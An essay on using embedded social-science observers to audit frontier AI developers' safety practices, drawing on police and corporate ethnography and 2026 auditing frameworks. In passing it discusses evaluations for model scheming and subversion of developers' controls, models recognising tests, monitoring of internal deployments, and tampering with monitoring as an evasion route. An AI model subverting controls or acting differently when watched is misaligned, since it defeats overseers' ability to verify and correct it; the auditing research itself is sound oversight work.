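# Embedded independent observation as a way of auditing AI developers' safety practices

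## What embedded observation is and how AI safety claims are checked now

Embedded observation is the study of an organisation from inside by people who do not answer to its management. The observers stay for weeks or months, watch people do their ordinary work, talk with them, keep a record and report what they find. Social scientists have long studied police forces and workplaces this way, and AI companies are a newer candidate. The firms that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, publish many statements about how safe their models are and how carefully their staff work, but outsiders have few ways to check them. So far, outsiders have mostly either tested the models or reviewed company documents and questioned staff. It is not yet clear whether social scientists watching from inside could do better, or for which statements.

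Employees also see inside a company, and they see more than most visitors do, but management sets their tasks and can end their jobs. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports on compliance work at a company where the paper's first author was serving as AI governance officer. The job gave the author access to preparatory conversations with leadership, which outsiders rarely hear. But the author had also designed the workshop under study, had a professional stake in its success, and acknowledged that members of an organisation can miss patterns an outsider would notice. A second author with no tie to the company met the first weekly and challenged overclaiming. This was a sensible precaution, but the study was not embedded observation as defined here, because the author inside the company still answered to management.

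A journalist does not answer to the company's management either, but usually has to rely on people who choose to talk and seldom sits in on meetings. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses a suspected wrong. The disclosure can be decisive, but it leaves ordinary days unrecorded, so it is hard to tell whether the wrong was a lapse or routine. A site visit lasts hours or a few days, and the host sets the itinerary. A regulatory inspector has a legal right of entry and rules to check against, whereas an observer typically has neither and is there because the company agreed. An inspector who stays on site long-term is an embedded observer in most respects, with legal powers added. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that US regulation of nuclear plants and of systemically important financial institutions already relies on embedded staff.

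Where entry depends on consent, gatekeepers are the people or bodies who can grant, narrow or withdraw a researcher's access. At an AI company, the gatekeeper might be the chief executive, the legal department, or even a team lead who stops sending meeting invitations. An access agreement sets out in writing what the observer may see, keep and publish.

Working inside a company can also distort an observer's findings. One risk is reactivity, where people change their behaviour because they are being observed. Engineers who notice an observer taking notes may voice safety doubts they would otherwise have kept to themselves, or they may have awkward conversations where the observer can't hear them. The other risk is capture, where the observer's judgement shifts towards the interests of the people observed because of friendship, money or the hope of being invited back.

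### Three kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a developer's statement about a model's properties, the company's practices, or how the company reached a decision. Each kind of claim requires different evidence.

Claims about models concern what a model can or will do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives an example in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026): strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion. "Subversion" here means undermining the methods developers use to align and control the model or its successors. Claims about practice concern what the company routinely does, such as monitoring every model that staff use internally. Claims about decisions concern a single event, for instance that the company followed its own rules before a given release.

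A tester can run a model again later. Safety practices vary between teams and from day to day, so anyone checking them has to sample them over time. A decision happens once and leaves only people's memories and some records, which their authors may have written with later readers in mind.

The kinds of claims also depend on one another. Apollo Research lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue, and one is that no model ever attempted subversion during internal deployment. Supporting that claim, which appears to be about a model, requires knowing which deployments the monitors covered, who read the alerts, and what that person did with doubtful ones. These are facts about the developer's practices, which testing the model cannot establish.

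### Model evaluations and document audits

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators need access to the model, most often through an API, which lets outside software send it requests and receive its answers. They give the model questions or tasks, or attack it to see whether its safeguards hold (red-teaming). With better access, they may also get a version without the usual refusals, or the model's written intermediate reasoning. The evaluation produces scores, some examples of failures, and a conclusion such as "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

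Such a conclusion has known limits. A model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find, and Brundage and colleagues report that testers rarely get more than a few weeks and often only days. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research raises three objections to testing only the finished model. Some of the most severe risks may arise while the company is using a model internally, long before release. A model may recognise that it is being tested. And much of the danger comes from how the company handles a model, for example whether its monitoring covers every deployment and what staff do when a model behaves worryingly. This last objection matters most here because better tests would not resolve it.

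A document audit checks safety claims against records, written answers and arranged interviews. The auditor might read internal risk assessments, incident reports, board minutes, decision logs, emails approving a release and signed statements from management. The auditor then writes a report on what they examined, what they concluded and how much confidence the conclusion deserves. In an early example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Because it had also read unredacted material, it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

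Documents can show how a company works and makes decisions, which a model test cannot. But they may lack detail, or describe the procedure rather than the work people did. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle issues such as fairness, transparency and safety in AI. In one of these, a field study by Passi and Jackson, poor records of how a team had chosen its measures left the evaluation results ambiguous. More recent studies in the review describe documentation as a more standard part of the job, and even a performance target for some staff. Practitioners in some of those studies also worry that it is becoming a compliance exercise. An auditor who reads only the finished document will have a hard time telling whether it reflects the actual work or was written mainly for compliance.

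### The *Frontier AI Auditing* framework

The fullest attempt to organise all this is a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation is broader and includes any measurement or analysis of a system or the organisation that runs it. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so the paper partly describes how people in the field would like it to develop.

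Its central argument is that auditors should judge the company as a whole. The paper calls the mistake of judging the whole from a part an "abstraction error". For example, a flagship product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. Or auditors may test one configuration of a system, and the company may then relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool.

To express how far anyone should trust an audit, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

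| Level | Typical length | What the auditors work from | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, some internal information, interviews with key staff; company statements largely on trust | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments, repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
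| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models; authority to examine any process or decision; continuous access to safety-related communications | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, rewards for whistleblowers | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

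The paper recommends AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. It puts the cost of the upper two levels at several million dollars a year. It counts METR's sabotage review among the first AAL-1 audits, and considers AAL-3 possible by early 2027 at best and AAL-4 by late 2027, both only with heavy investment. At AAL-1, auditors cannot detect a gap between documented and actual practice, and at AAL-2 they can detect one only in the areas they sample.

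Auditors rely heavily on interviews to close that gap. At AAL-1 they ask key staff about governance and reporting lines. At AAL-2 they interview people in safety, security, policy and product to learn how decisions are made in practice, as opposed to in stated policy, and at AAL-3 they can interview all relevant personnel. When the paper came out, interviewing was far more limited, with only one staff member interviewed among the deeper pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of.

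The paper's appendix on types of access goes beyond interviews to include casual conversations with employees, attendance at meetings, and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish. These are close to what an ethnographer does. The paper does not name them as methods at any of its four levels, though the authority to examine any process at AAL-3 would presumably cover them.

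Brundage and colleagues say that an audit should cover safety culture. In their view, a habit of cutting corners, revealed in staff interviews, may point to gaps in the technical safeguards, and auditors should ask whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. They class culture among the slow-moving parts of an organisation, which warrant a deep assessment once or twice a year, and AAL-3 includes a culture assessment across departments. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of safety culture at any frontier AI company, and their paper is less clear about how an auditor would do one. The periodic schedule is also debatable, because a culture may change slowly but is visible in small daily events, and an auditor who visits once a year will mostly hear people describe it.

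Continuous access addresses a different problem, which is that a company can change its systems within days of an audit and make the findings out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest a technical remedy, such as equipment that sends a small, agreed stream of information out of a data centre and lets nothing back in. Their "low-tech" alternative is an embedded auditor with about as much access to information as an ordinary employee, or more. The purpose of embedding in this framework is to catch changes that would invalidate earlier findings, and studying how people work would be a by-product.

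### Technical evaluators and social scientists

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access that is close to an employee's, or was promised to be. Companies began putting this idea into practice in autumn 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leading developers committed in September to giving outsiders employee-like access. Anthropic then opened internal systems to METR, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot's terms as much more restrictive than the promised access. The evaluators are mostly technical specialists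 studying technical questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team is looking for signs that models subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it is examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

A social scientist trained in ethnography would pay attention to different things in the same building. Ethnographers spend long periods among the people they study and record what they observe in field notes. They learn to treat what people say about their work and what they do as separate evidence, and to look into any discrepancies. Suppose a test for deception gives a worrying result two days before a launch. A technical evaluator would ask whether the test measures deception properly and whether the result replicates. An ethnographer would ask who heard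 about the result, whether the engineer who ran the test described it as alarming or as noise, whether anyone junior objected, and whether the conversation changed after somebody mentioned the launch date.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues that a safety culture grows out of organisational and social dynamics, and that a company cannot install one like a component. Among other things, such a culture gives a junior pilot or operator permission to override a senior one when safety demands it. An auditor can easily find a written rule that any employee may halt a release. An interview might also reveal whether anyone has ever tried and how colleagues treated that person afterwards, if the right person agreed to talk. An observer who is around for months has more chances to see someone try, or to notice that nobody does.

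Little of the existing research on AI companies works like this. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 surveys and 26 workshops, with some overlap. Only three reported contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches people at work and questions them as they go. The review finds that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI since 2019 and that the work has become more professional. Much of this rests on what practitioners told researchers, and the authors themselves caution that people who recognise a value do not always give it priority in daily work. They call for more ethnographic and long-running studies. (The tasks their studies most often examined were fairness testing, explainability and documentation, so the picture may fit a frontier developer's safety decisions only loosely.)

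*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, who followed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions and found close networks and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Because the ethnography covers a community of researchers and funders, it does not show how a company decides to ship a model. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) had already called for social scientists to work on AI safety, but by researching human rationality, emotion and bias so that alignment methods would work with actual people. OpenAI planned to employ these social scientists, not to have them study the company.

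An ethnographer working alone would be at a disadvantage in these companies. Much of the work happens in code and chat channels, and an observer who cannot follow why a team changed the scoring of a test will probably not realise that the change mattered. A mixed team is the natural answer, but it may be hard to form. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value research on people less than their colleagues did and to collaborate across disciplines less often. The survey was about studying how AI affects people, so it is only indirect evidence of attitudes to studying developers. Still, technical organisations have supplied most of the first embedded evaluators, and if their staff share these attitudes, they may not think to include an ethnographer.

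## How outside researchers get in and stay in

Outside researchers need someone at the company to let them in. Cunliffe and Alcadipani da Silveira (2016), in *The Politics of Access in Fieldwork*, distinguish primary access, which is permission to enter an organisation, from secondary access, which means reaching the people and information inside it. A researcher may have primary access for months and never get much secondary access. Social scientists have found both hard to get in police forces and corporations, where managers often see a risk of embarrassment and little benefit in letting a stranger watch.

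### The first approach

Around 1970 John Van Maanen, a graduate student in California, wanted to follow police recruits through their training and out onto the streets. *The Professional Apprentice* (Van Maanen and Kolb, 1982) compares how he got access with how Deborah Kolb got to watch labour mediators settle disputes. Fourteen police departments turned him down, most often because of the legal complications his presence might create. After six months of refusals, he came across a psychology professor at his own university who had once run encounter groups (sessions in which people practise talking frankly with each other) for senior officers in a large city he calls Union City. The professor won the commanders over. Within a week Van Maanen flew out, spent an afternoon with the chief and his aides, and got permission. His proposal was presumably much the same as the one fourteen departments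 had rejected, but now someone the commanders trusted was vouching for him.

Kolb needed similar help. The director of a state mediation agency worried that she would get in the way and that confidential matters would leak. He gave in only after a dean at her university telephoned several times, and he later explained that he owed the dean a favour.

Didier Fassin, a French anthropologist, got access without a go-between. He told an interviewer that he wrote to the commissioner of a large police district near Paris, expecting trouble, and the commissioner called back at once. When they met, the commissioner cut short Fassin's introduction because he had already looked him up online. Fassin later ran the same search and found that the top results were his papers and interviews on social inequality, so the commissioner must have had some idea of the kind of researcher he was letting in. According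 to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Research on the Police*, nobody had done an ethnography of patrol work in France before, largely because the authorities would not authorise one. Fassin spent fifteen months at the station and went out at night with an anti-crime squad.

Corporations seem to be at least as hard to enter. The American sociologist Robert Jackall studied the working ethics of corporate managers in the 1980s for his book *Moral Mazes*. In a later talk, *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009), he named his three main field sites as a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm. Another thirty-six corporations ultimately denied him full access, though he gathered some material in them.

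Some refusals are less plain. Monahan and Fisher (2015), in *Strategies for Obtaining Access to Secretive or Guarded Organizations*, draw on their fieldwork at places such as government intelligence centres and companies that run drug trials. They point out that public relations staff are employed both to answer outside requests and to filter them. A researcher who has had several courteous replies but no visit will find it hard to argue that the organisation ignored the request.

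### What each side promises

Van Maanen gained access on easy terms. He promised not to identify the people, places or department in anything he wrote, and he offered progress reports, which nobody ever asked for. The commanders did not ask for control over what he published and seemed concerned only that he pay his own way.

Anonymity was the main thing he had to offer. Someone checking a safety claim has to name the company, because the public can't use a finding about an unnamed AI company to judge whether Anthropic or OpenAI keeps its word. The company therefore takes a bigger risk than the Union City police did, and will probably want more in exchange.

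Kolb's agreement with the state agency looked much stricter. The director barred her from recording proceedings and from attending off-the-record meetings, required his clearance before she published any findings, and warned that a single complaint from a mediator would end the study. In practice, nobody enforced the rules on recording, meetings or publication. The director had little to do with daily mediation, the mediators made their own arrangements with her, and he left office before she finished. This worked out well for Kolb, but it depended on the director's inattention, and a more attentive successor could just as easily have enforced the rules.

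Fassin's own obligations are harder to set out as terms. He has written of his loyalty to the police, which he bases on professional duty. He also felt bound to the other people in his study, including the young people the squads policed, and these loyalties sometimes conflicted.

Organisations may also ask researchers to work for them as a condition of entry. Monahan and Fisher describe researchers who write reports or grant proposals, give lectures or analyse data in return for access, and warn of unclear consent, disputes over who owns the results, and self-censorship. This would be especially problematic in an AI company, because an observer who helped draft the company's risk report would later have to judge its quality.

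### Acceptance by the people observed

Before training began, the captain in charge and several of his staff suggested that Van Maanen pose as an ordinary recruit. He refused because he thought that if the recruits found him out, none of them would speak to him again, and until then he would depend on senior officers who could expose him whenever they liked. He joined the academy class openly as a researcher and stayed for about three months. One veteran told him that anyone willing to put up with the academy "can't be all bad".

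He also kept his distance from management. He turned down lunches and drinks with the academy staff, and before joining the patrols he met union representatives, partly to convince them that he was not spying for the bosses. Then he spent four months in the back of patrol cars, eight to ten hours a day, six days a week. Most officers came to treat him as a kind of reserve officer who could handle the radio or some light paperwork. For two or three he was more or less a working partner, and he sometimes frisked and handcuffed suspects. This earned him trust, but it also made him part of the events he was there to describe. Members of the public often took him for a detective or a senior officer. The officers usually told them that they were in charge themselves, but neither he nor the officers ever told them that he was a researcher.

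Kolb had the opposite difficulty, because nobody knew how to treat her. One mediator was reluctant to answer her questions and told her about two earlier academics who had baffled him by asking about his theory of group dynamics. Kolb then asked him to explain a case as if she were Jim Jackson, a trainee in the office, and he talked for twenty minutes. People seem to find it easier to explain their work to someone in a role they already know.

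That role also determines what the observer hears. Van Maanen concedes that because he sided with the lower ranks, he was more likely to hear resentment about discipline than if he had attached himself to police managers. In an AI company, an observer whom the engineers see as one of their own may hear a lot about pressure from executives and little about the engineers' own shortcuts.

### How access narrows, widens and ends

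One evening, after a call in a Black neighbourhood, Van Maanen had what he thought was a mild and entertaining debate with an officer about residential desegregation. The officer told his friends about Van Maanen's liberal views, and none of them would work with him again, even though he still had the chief's permission.

Kolb lost access to one mediator's cases, though he never openly refused her. The parties to one dispute could not agree on what they had settled, and their lawyers tried to get her notes as evidence. She assured the mediator that she would destroy the notes rather than hand them over. He appeared to accept this, but from then on he never seemed to have a case starting when she called.

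Rafael Alcadipani got formal approval to study a police force in Latin America but gained access only later, through an informal agreement, as he and Cunliffe recount in detail. An acquaintance put him in touch with a commander. The commander and six senior officers heard his proposal, told him that ethnography was unscientific and then, to his surprise, approved the study. But each time he tried to visit, somebody asked for another letter from his university or cited security, so he couldn't begin. About a year later, when protests broke out across the country, he started going to demonstrations and handing his business card to whoever was in charge. After some months, a colonel told him, "We will not formalize it, but you can do it." The colonel emailed his subordinates, and Alcadipani could then sit in on meetings and follow officers at work.

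But the informal arrangement made access depend on staying friendly with the force. Officers introduced Alcadipani as a friend of the force, and academics who criticise it become "non-friends", lose their access and rarely get it back. A researcher who knows this has a reason to go easy on the force while still inside. *Maintaining Research Access in Police Organizations* (1978) treats early termination as a normal hazard of such work. It advises researchers to make specific plans for it and to keep explaining the research to patrol officers as well as their chiefs.

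How researchers leave, including what they publish, affects whoever seeks access next. Some Union City officers were angry when they read what Van Maanen had published. They objected more to his choice of what to report than to its accuracy, and they questioned the character of a man who would report it. Even so, he went back several times. Cram (2016) observes that very public exposés of police misconduct have made the people who control access more anxious. In France, the access Fassin had for his study may have been available only briefly. The publisher's page for his *Enforcing Order* quotes a Times Higher Education judgement that, given his difficulties with access, nobody would do such work there again for some time.

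The same concern applies to any audit meant to continue. If a critical report makes the next visit less likely, a company with a poor record will be observed less often than one with a good record.

### Going in covertly

Researchers can get around a gatekeeper by not asking for permission. The classic workplace example is Melville Dalton's *Men Who Manage* (1959, republished 2017). Dalton, an industrial sociologist, studied three factories and a department store in an American industrial region and gave them all invented names. He worked in two of the factories, which he called Milo and Fruhling, before and during part of the research, and his contact with the firms lasted more than a decade. Cunliffe and Alcadipani da Silveira class the work with studies that relied on informal consent or undercover observation.

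At Milo, which had about 8,000 workers, Dalton charted the key managers by their unofficial influence and compared the result with the official chart. He traced how managers quietly got round cost controls, and how the firms used their own materials and services to reward people for help they could not officially recognise, a practice that blurred into theft. He wrote that the larger part of many of these problems was "officially non-existent". Dalton thought studies based on interviews and questionnaires, such as those by the magazine *Fortune*, often did not get close enough to see that part. He also found that spokesmen could mislead without meaning to, since someone who knows the official promotion policy well may not know what gets people promoted.

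Secrecy may have added fairly little to what Dalton learned. He was also there for years, did the work, and knew whom to ask. Van Maanen was open about his research and still saw a good deal that the police would not have shown a visitor. The benefit of secrecy may be confined to matters that people would hide from a known researcher however long that researcher stayed. In an AI company, this might include a manager telling a team to stop writing down its doubts.

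Covert research raises an ethical problem because it takes away people's choice about being studied. Someone who knows about a study can decline to take part or keep quiet in front of the researcher, but a deceived colleague cannot. Monahan and Fisher accept that covert work may occasionally be necessary if the social need is vital, other approaches have failed or would fail, and an ethics board has approved it. Even then, they doubt that it can be fully ethical. They add that subjects in scientific and high-tech settings will probably find out, may sue, and may refuse access to every later researcher. Because of rules on informed consent in Britain, North America and Australia, researchers there can no longer easily do what Dalton did.

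Some cases fall between open and covert research. Cunliffe and Alcadipani da Silveira mention the sociologist Loïc Wacquant, who joined a boxing gym as an ordinary member and got approval for his research only after sixteen months. Monahan and Fisher cite a researcher in an American nursing home who did not announce his study but answered honestly if anyone asked.

Outsiders can hardly check covert findings, which is a further objection to using them for verification. Dalton gave his factories false names, so no reader can go to the one he calls Milo and ask whether he got it right. An open observer can show a draft to the people it describes, and Van Maanen and Kolb count those people's reactions among the more stringent tests of fieldwork. A covert observer cannot do this without ending the study. A covert researcher on the payroll also answers to management like any other employee, so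 the work would not count as embedded observation. A company could dismiss the resulting report as the story of one employee who had lied to colleagues.

### Who says yes, and what they choose to show

Jackall's three sites were not a random sample of American corporations, and Union City was the one department that agreed after fourteen had refused. If the organisations that admit observers differ from the ones that refuse, findings from the first group will be misleading about the second. Suppose ten companies build advanced AI models, five careful and five careless. Four of the careful ones admit observers, but only one of the careless ones does. Observers would find good practice in 80% of the companies they entered, when the true share across all ten is 50%.

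With real organisations it is much harder to say which way the bias runs. A police force with nothing to hide might welcome a researcher, but so might one whose chief has no idea what the researcher will find. The colonel let Alcadipani in when his force was under heavy criticism for its handling of demonstrations. Van Maanen got in through a chance acquaintance, but this access was not quite random, because it involved a police commander who had sat in an encounter group, and most commanders probably never have.

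Hosts can still influence what an observer sees after they let her in. Kolb waited two months for her first federal case. In retrospect she thinks the mediators were waiting for disputes in which they knew the negotiators well, so that her presence would be less awkward. An observer can be given the comfortable cases first in this way even if nobody intends to deceive her. A safety lead at an AI company could, for example, send an observer to the team that is proudest of its work.

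Gatekeepers also choose which researchers to admit. Monahan and Fisher found that people in guarded organisations often read an applicant's publications to see whether the applicant's politics match their own. The commissioner who admitted Fassin evidently did not object to his publications, but other gatekeepers may well prefer a less critical researcher.

How much these selection problems matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. If a company states that no model ships without a completed safety review and an observer sees one ship without it, the statement is false, however the observer gained access. The finding is even more worrying if the company picked the team, because it presumably picked a good one. Selection is a bigger problem when observers find nothing wrong, because twenty careful meetings in a team that management chose are little evidence about the company's other teams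 and none about other companies. For an audit of a single company, the steering of observers within it is therefore the more serious problem. Differences between companies that admit observers and companies that refuse them become serious when the conclusions are about the whole industry.

Jackall wrote about what "all bureaucracies" require of their members, which is a broad claim to base on three main sites. He was more cautious when an interviewer asked about newer, decentralised firms (Laroche and Jackall, 2006). He said that whether personal ties matter as much there was an empirical question and that he had done no extensive fieldwork in such firms, though his hunch was that these ties might matter even more.

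Repeating a study elsewhere is a partial check on the original. In *Observations on the Making of a Police Officer*, Moskos (2015) says he and Van Maanen agreed that a follow-up to Van Maanen's study was well overdue. Moskos then got access in Baltimore and planned to follow an academy class for six months and its members on the streets for another six. Such a study can suggest whether recruits in different cities have the same experiences, but it cannot confirm what Van Maanen wrote about a city he had promised not to name.

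Researchers can also learn about organizations that refuse them access. Monahan and Fisher report that the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson could not observe nuclear weapons scientists in their laboratories, so he got to know them in churches, hiking groups and bars, and read activists' accounts and specialist journals. Monahan and Fisher also recommend trade conferences, where company representatives are often keen to talk. An observer could use these methods to learn what an AI developer's engineers think of its safety culture, but not whether its monitoring of internal models covers every deployment.

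### Access inside an AI company

In an AI company the work is spread over several places, and different people can close each of them.

| Place or source | What an observer might learn | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | Who consults whom, and who gets left out before a launch | Security staff, by changing what a badge opens |
| Meetings | How people argue over a doubtful test result | Whoever sends the invitations |
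| Chat channels | Objections that never reach a formal document | Administrators, or staff who switch to private messages |
| Code | Whether someone changed the scoring of a test, and when | Engineers and security staff who set permissions |
| Training records | What data and settings went into a model, and how it behaved along the way | Research leads, and lawyers protecting trade secrets |
| Staff | What people believe happened and why | Managers, communications staff, and each employee |

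Partial access can be nearly useless. An observer who can enter the office but can't read the company's chat would miss much of what staff discuss. One who can read the code but not the discussion around it might find that an engineer had raised the threshold for failing a test the week before a release, but couldn't tell whether the change corrected a mistake or hid a problem.

Van Maanen and Kolb noticed that an organisation's structure affects how researchers gain access. In the steeply hierarchical police department, the chief's approval got the study going in less than two weeks. The federal mediators worked alone and answered only loosely to a regional office. Kolb got the first clearance easily but then had to negotiate access to each case. AI companies probably combine both structures. A chief executive can have an observer's accounts opened in a day, but the people who run particular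 experiments still decide whom they invite and what they explain. The observer would have to win them over one at a time, perhaps by behaving like a new hire who needs to learn how things work, a role that staff at a fast-growing company should know well.

The most important term in the access agreement is whether the observer has a standing right to look or has to ask each time. A standing right lets the observer open any channel or join any meeting within an agreed scope, and the company has to justify any exceptions. An observer who has to ask must justify each request, and the company learns what the observer is interested in while its people get time to prepare. Kolb had to ask case by case when she studied the federal mediators, since each mediator had to be willing, the parties had to agree, and some cases might stay closed to her altogether. Brundage and colleagues propose a standing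 right for their third level of audit, with the authority to examine any process or decision.

A company has decent reasons not to grant unlimited access. Chat channels contain medical and family matters, and a leaked training method could be very valuable to a competitor. The company could meet most of these concerns by listing the closed areas in advance, so that nobody can add one later to avoid an awkward question. For anything else that still requires a request, the observer could log what they asked for, when, and what happened, including delays as well as refusals. In the police force Alcadipani studied, such a log would have revealed the difference between formal and real access within weeks.

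Even a standing right of access does not guarantee cooperation. Officers in Union City could decline to work with a researcher whom their chief had approved, and engineers can avoid an observer by moving a conversation to a phone call. The right also lasts only as long as the company consents, unless a law backs it, as with an inspector's right of entry. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI granted in 2026 depends on such consent. An administrator can close an observer's accounts in a few minutes. An agreement that requires notice and a written reason would not prevent this, but it would leave a record that the observer could make public.

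## How observers watch, sample and record

An AI company may hold a dozen meetings worth observing in one afternoon, and even an observer with full access can attend only one at a time. The observer has to choose a meeting, decide what to write down, and later convince people who weren't there that the account is fair. Social scientists have two main ways of doing this. Ethnographers mostly decide what to observe as events unfold, and they write long notes. In systematic social observation, researchers use sampling to choose times and places in advance, and trained observers fill in the same form for every event they see so that the researchers can count and compare them.

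### Notes and forms

Suppose a safety engineer mentions at a morning meeting that the monitoring system flagged forty actions by an internal model overnight. A product manager asks whether any of them were "real". Somebody laughs, the engineer says probably not, and the meeting moves on. An ethnographer would jot down the words as exactly as possible, along with who was in the room and who kept quiet, and write up the notes the same day. The ethnographer's interpretation, perhaps that the laugh made it awkward to keep discussing the alerts, belongs in a separate part of the notes so that someone else can disagree with it later.

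A coded form for the same meeting might ask how many alerts staff mentioned, whether anyone had opened one, who decided to do nothing, and how many minutes it took. The form has no box for the laugh. But after two hundred forms the observer can estimate how often staff dismiss alerts unopened, which even excellent notes on a handful of meetings can't establish. It probably makes sense to start with notes, when the observer doesn't yet know what matters, and to design the form a few weeks in. (Airlines use forms in a similar way when they put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights.)

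Forms only work if everybody means the same thing by the categories. "Completed safety review" could mean that a reviewer read the evidence, or that someone ticked a box in the release software. *Police Corruption* (Punch, 2009) cites research done after a scandal in Amsterdam, which found that many police officers there still could not agree on what "corruption" covered. If an observer asks whether reviews are "done properly", people will interpret the question differently, so it is safer to record whether the reviewer opened the test results, and for how long.

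### The 1966 patrol study

The classic example of systematic observation is a study of police patrols that the sociologist Albert Reiss ran for a US presidential commission in the summer of 1966. For seven weeks, 36 observers, twelve in each city, went out with officers in Boston, Chicago and Washington. Black and Reiss write in *Studies of Crime and Law Enforcement in Major Metropolitan Areas* that they chose two precincts each in Boston and Chicago and four in Washington, all with fairly high crime rates so that the observers would see plenty of encounters. They tried to include one mainly Black and one mainly white precinct in each city.

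They sampled patrol units and shifts within the precincts, giving every unit the same chance of selection. They gave as much weight to the shift from late afternoon to midnight as to the other two shifts combined. Observers worked every day of the week, but slightly more on Thursdays, Fridays and Saturdays.

*The Impact of Organizational, Individual, and Situational Factors*, Friedrich's 1977 reanalysis of the data, describes two booklets that the observers carried. They filled in one for each encounter, much like a survey questionnaire, recording who took part, how the encounter began, and what the officers did formally and informally. They completed the other at the end of the shift, covering the shift as a whole and the officers, including their answers to questions the observer had casually asked during the shift about their job, their department and the people they dealt with.

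The observers recorded 5,360 mobilisations, or occasions that called for police action. In 28% of these the officers had no contact with any citizen, often because the caller had gone or nobody answered the door. In the rest, the observers described 11,244 citizens, up to five per encounter. They were not allowed to question citizens, and could not tell the social class of about a third of them. They recorded the class of these people as "not ascertained" rather than guessing, which makes the data more useful to anyone who later relies on it.

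Some of what the observers saw would have left no trace in police files. Officers sometimes answered a radio call by only driving past the address, or sent in false information about what they had done. In eleven cases an officer deliberately ignored someone trying to flag down the car. Nine of the eleven people were Black, though eleven cases are too few to support a firm conclusion about race. An auditor with every document the department owned would have missed all eleven, because an officer who ignores someone has no reason to write it down. Black and Reiss say more generally that supervisors know least about encounters that begin on the street, where the officer largely controls whether any record exists.

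The sample came from busy precincts with a lot of crime, so the figures describe patrol in places like these, not American policing as a whole. Similarly, an observer at an AI company who concentrates on the fortnight before each launch will see many more difficult decisions, but can't present the results as typical without also sampling some quiet fortnights.

With 36 observers, the ratings may also depend on who recorded them. One observer might call an officer "brusque" whom another would call "businesslike". Friedrich therefore calculated how similar each observer's ratings of officers' manner were to one another. If ratings by the same observer are much more alike than ratings by different observers, and all the observers had a similar mix of shifts, then some of the apparent differences between officers are really differences between observers.

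A more direct check is to have two observers record the same event without consulting each other. Raw agreement can mislead, because some of it arises by chance. If two people each tick "reviewer read the alert" 90% of the time, out of habit and regardless of what happened, they will agree in 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so agreement of 85% would be hardly better than guessing. Even when agreement isn't due to chance, the people being watched may have been performing for both observers.

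### What people do differently when someone is watching

Black and Reiss knew that critics would ask whether officers had behaved better because they were being watched. They declined to argue the point at length, but thought that the consistency of their findings, including those on the handling of suspects and on prejudice, made them more credible. In *Police brutality*, a later article based on a study in three large cities, Reiss (1968) concluded that brutality was "far from rare" and that the most likely victim was a lower-class man of either race. Since the evidence came from observers, officers must have committed some of this brutality with a researcher nearby.

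That is good evidence that an observer's presence did not stop all misconduct, but it doesn't show how much misconduct was prevented. The observers' records are best read as a minimum, and the rate on unobserved shifts may have been higher by an unknown amount.

Thirty years later, Richard Spano tried to measure the effect using the Project on Policing Neighborhoods, a large observational study of American patrol officers. According to *Concerns about safety, observer sex, and the decision to arrest*, the project was designed to collect two kinds of descriptive data on reactivity. Observers described some officers who were visibly self-conscious or angry at having a passenger and others who seemed quite at ease.

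Spano (2007), in *How does reactivity affect police behavior*, found that observed officers were 5.3 times more likely to become more proactive than less proactive. This ratio compares the two directions of change and doesn't measure how much extra work officers did. The extra activity was concentrated early in the fieldwork and was more common with female observers, who prompted it in more than a fifth of shifts. Spano attributes it partly to showing off and partly to worry about the observer's opinion.

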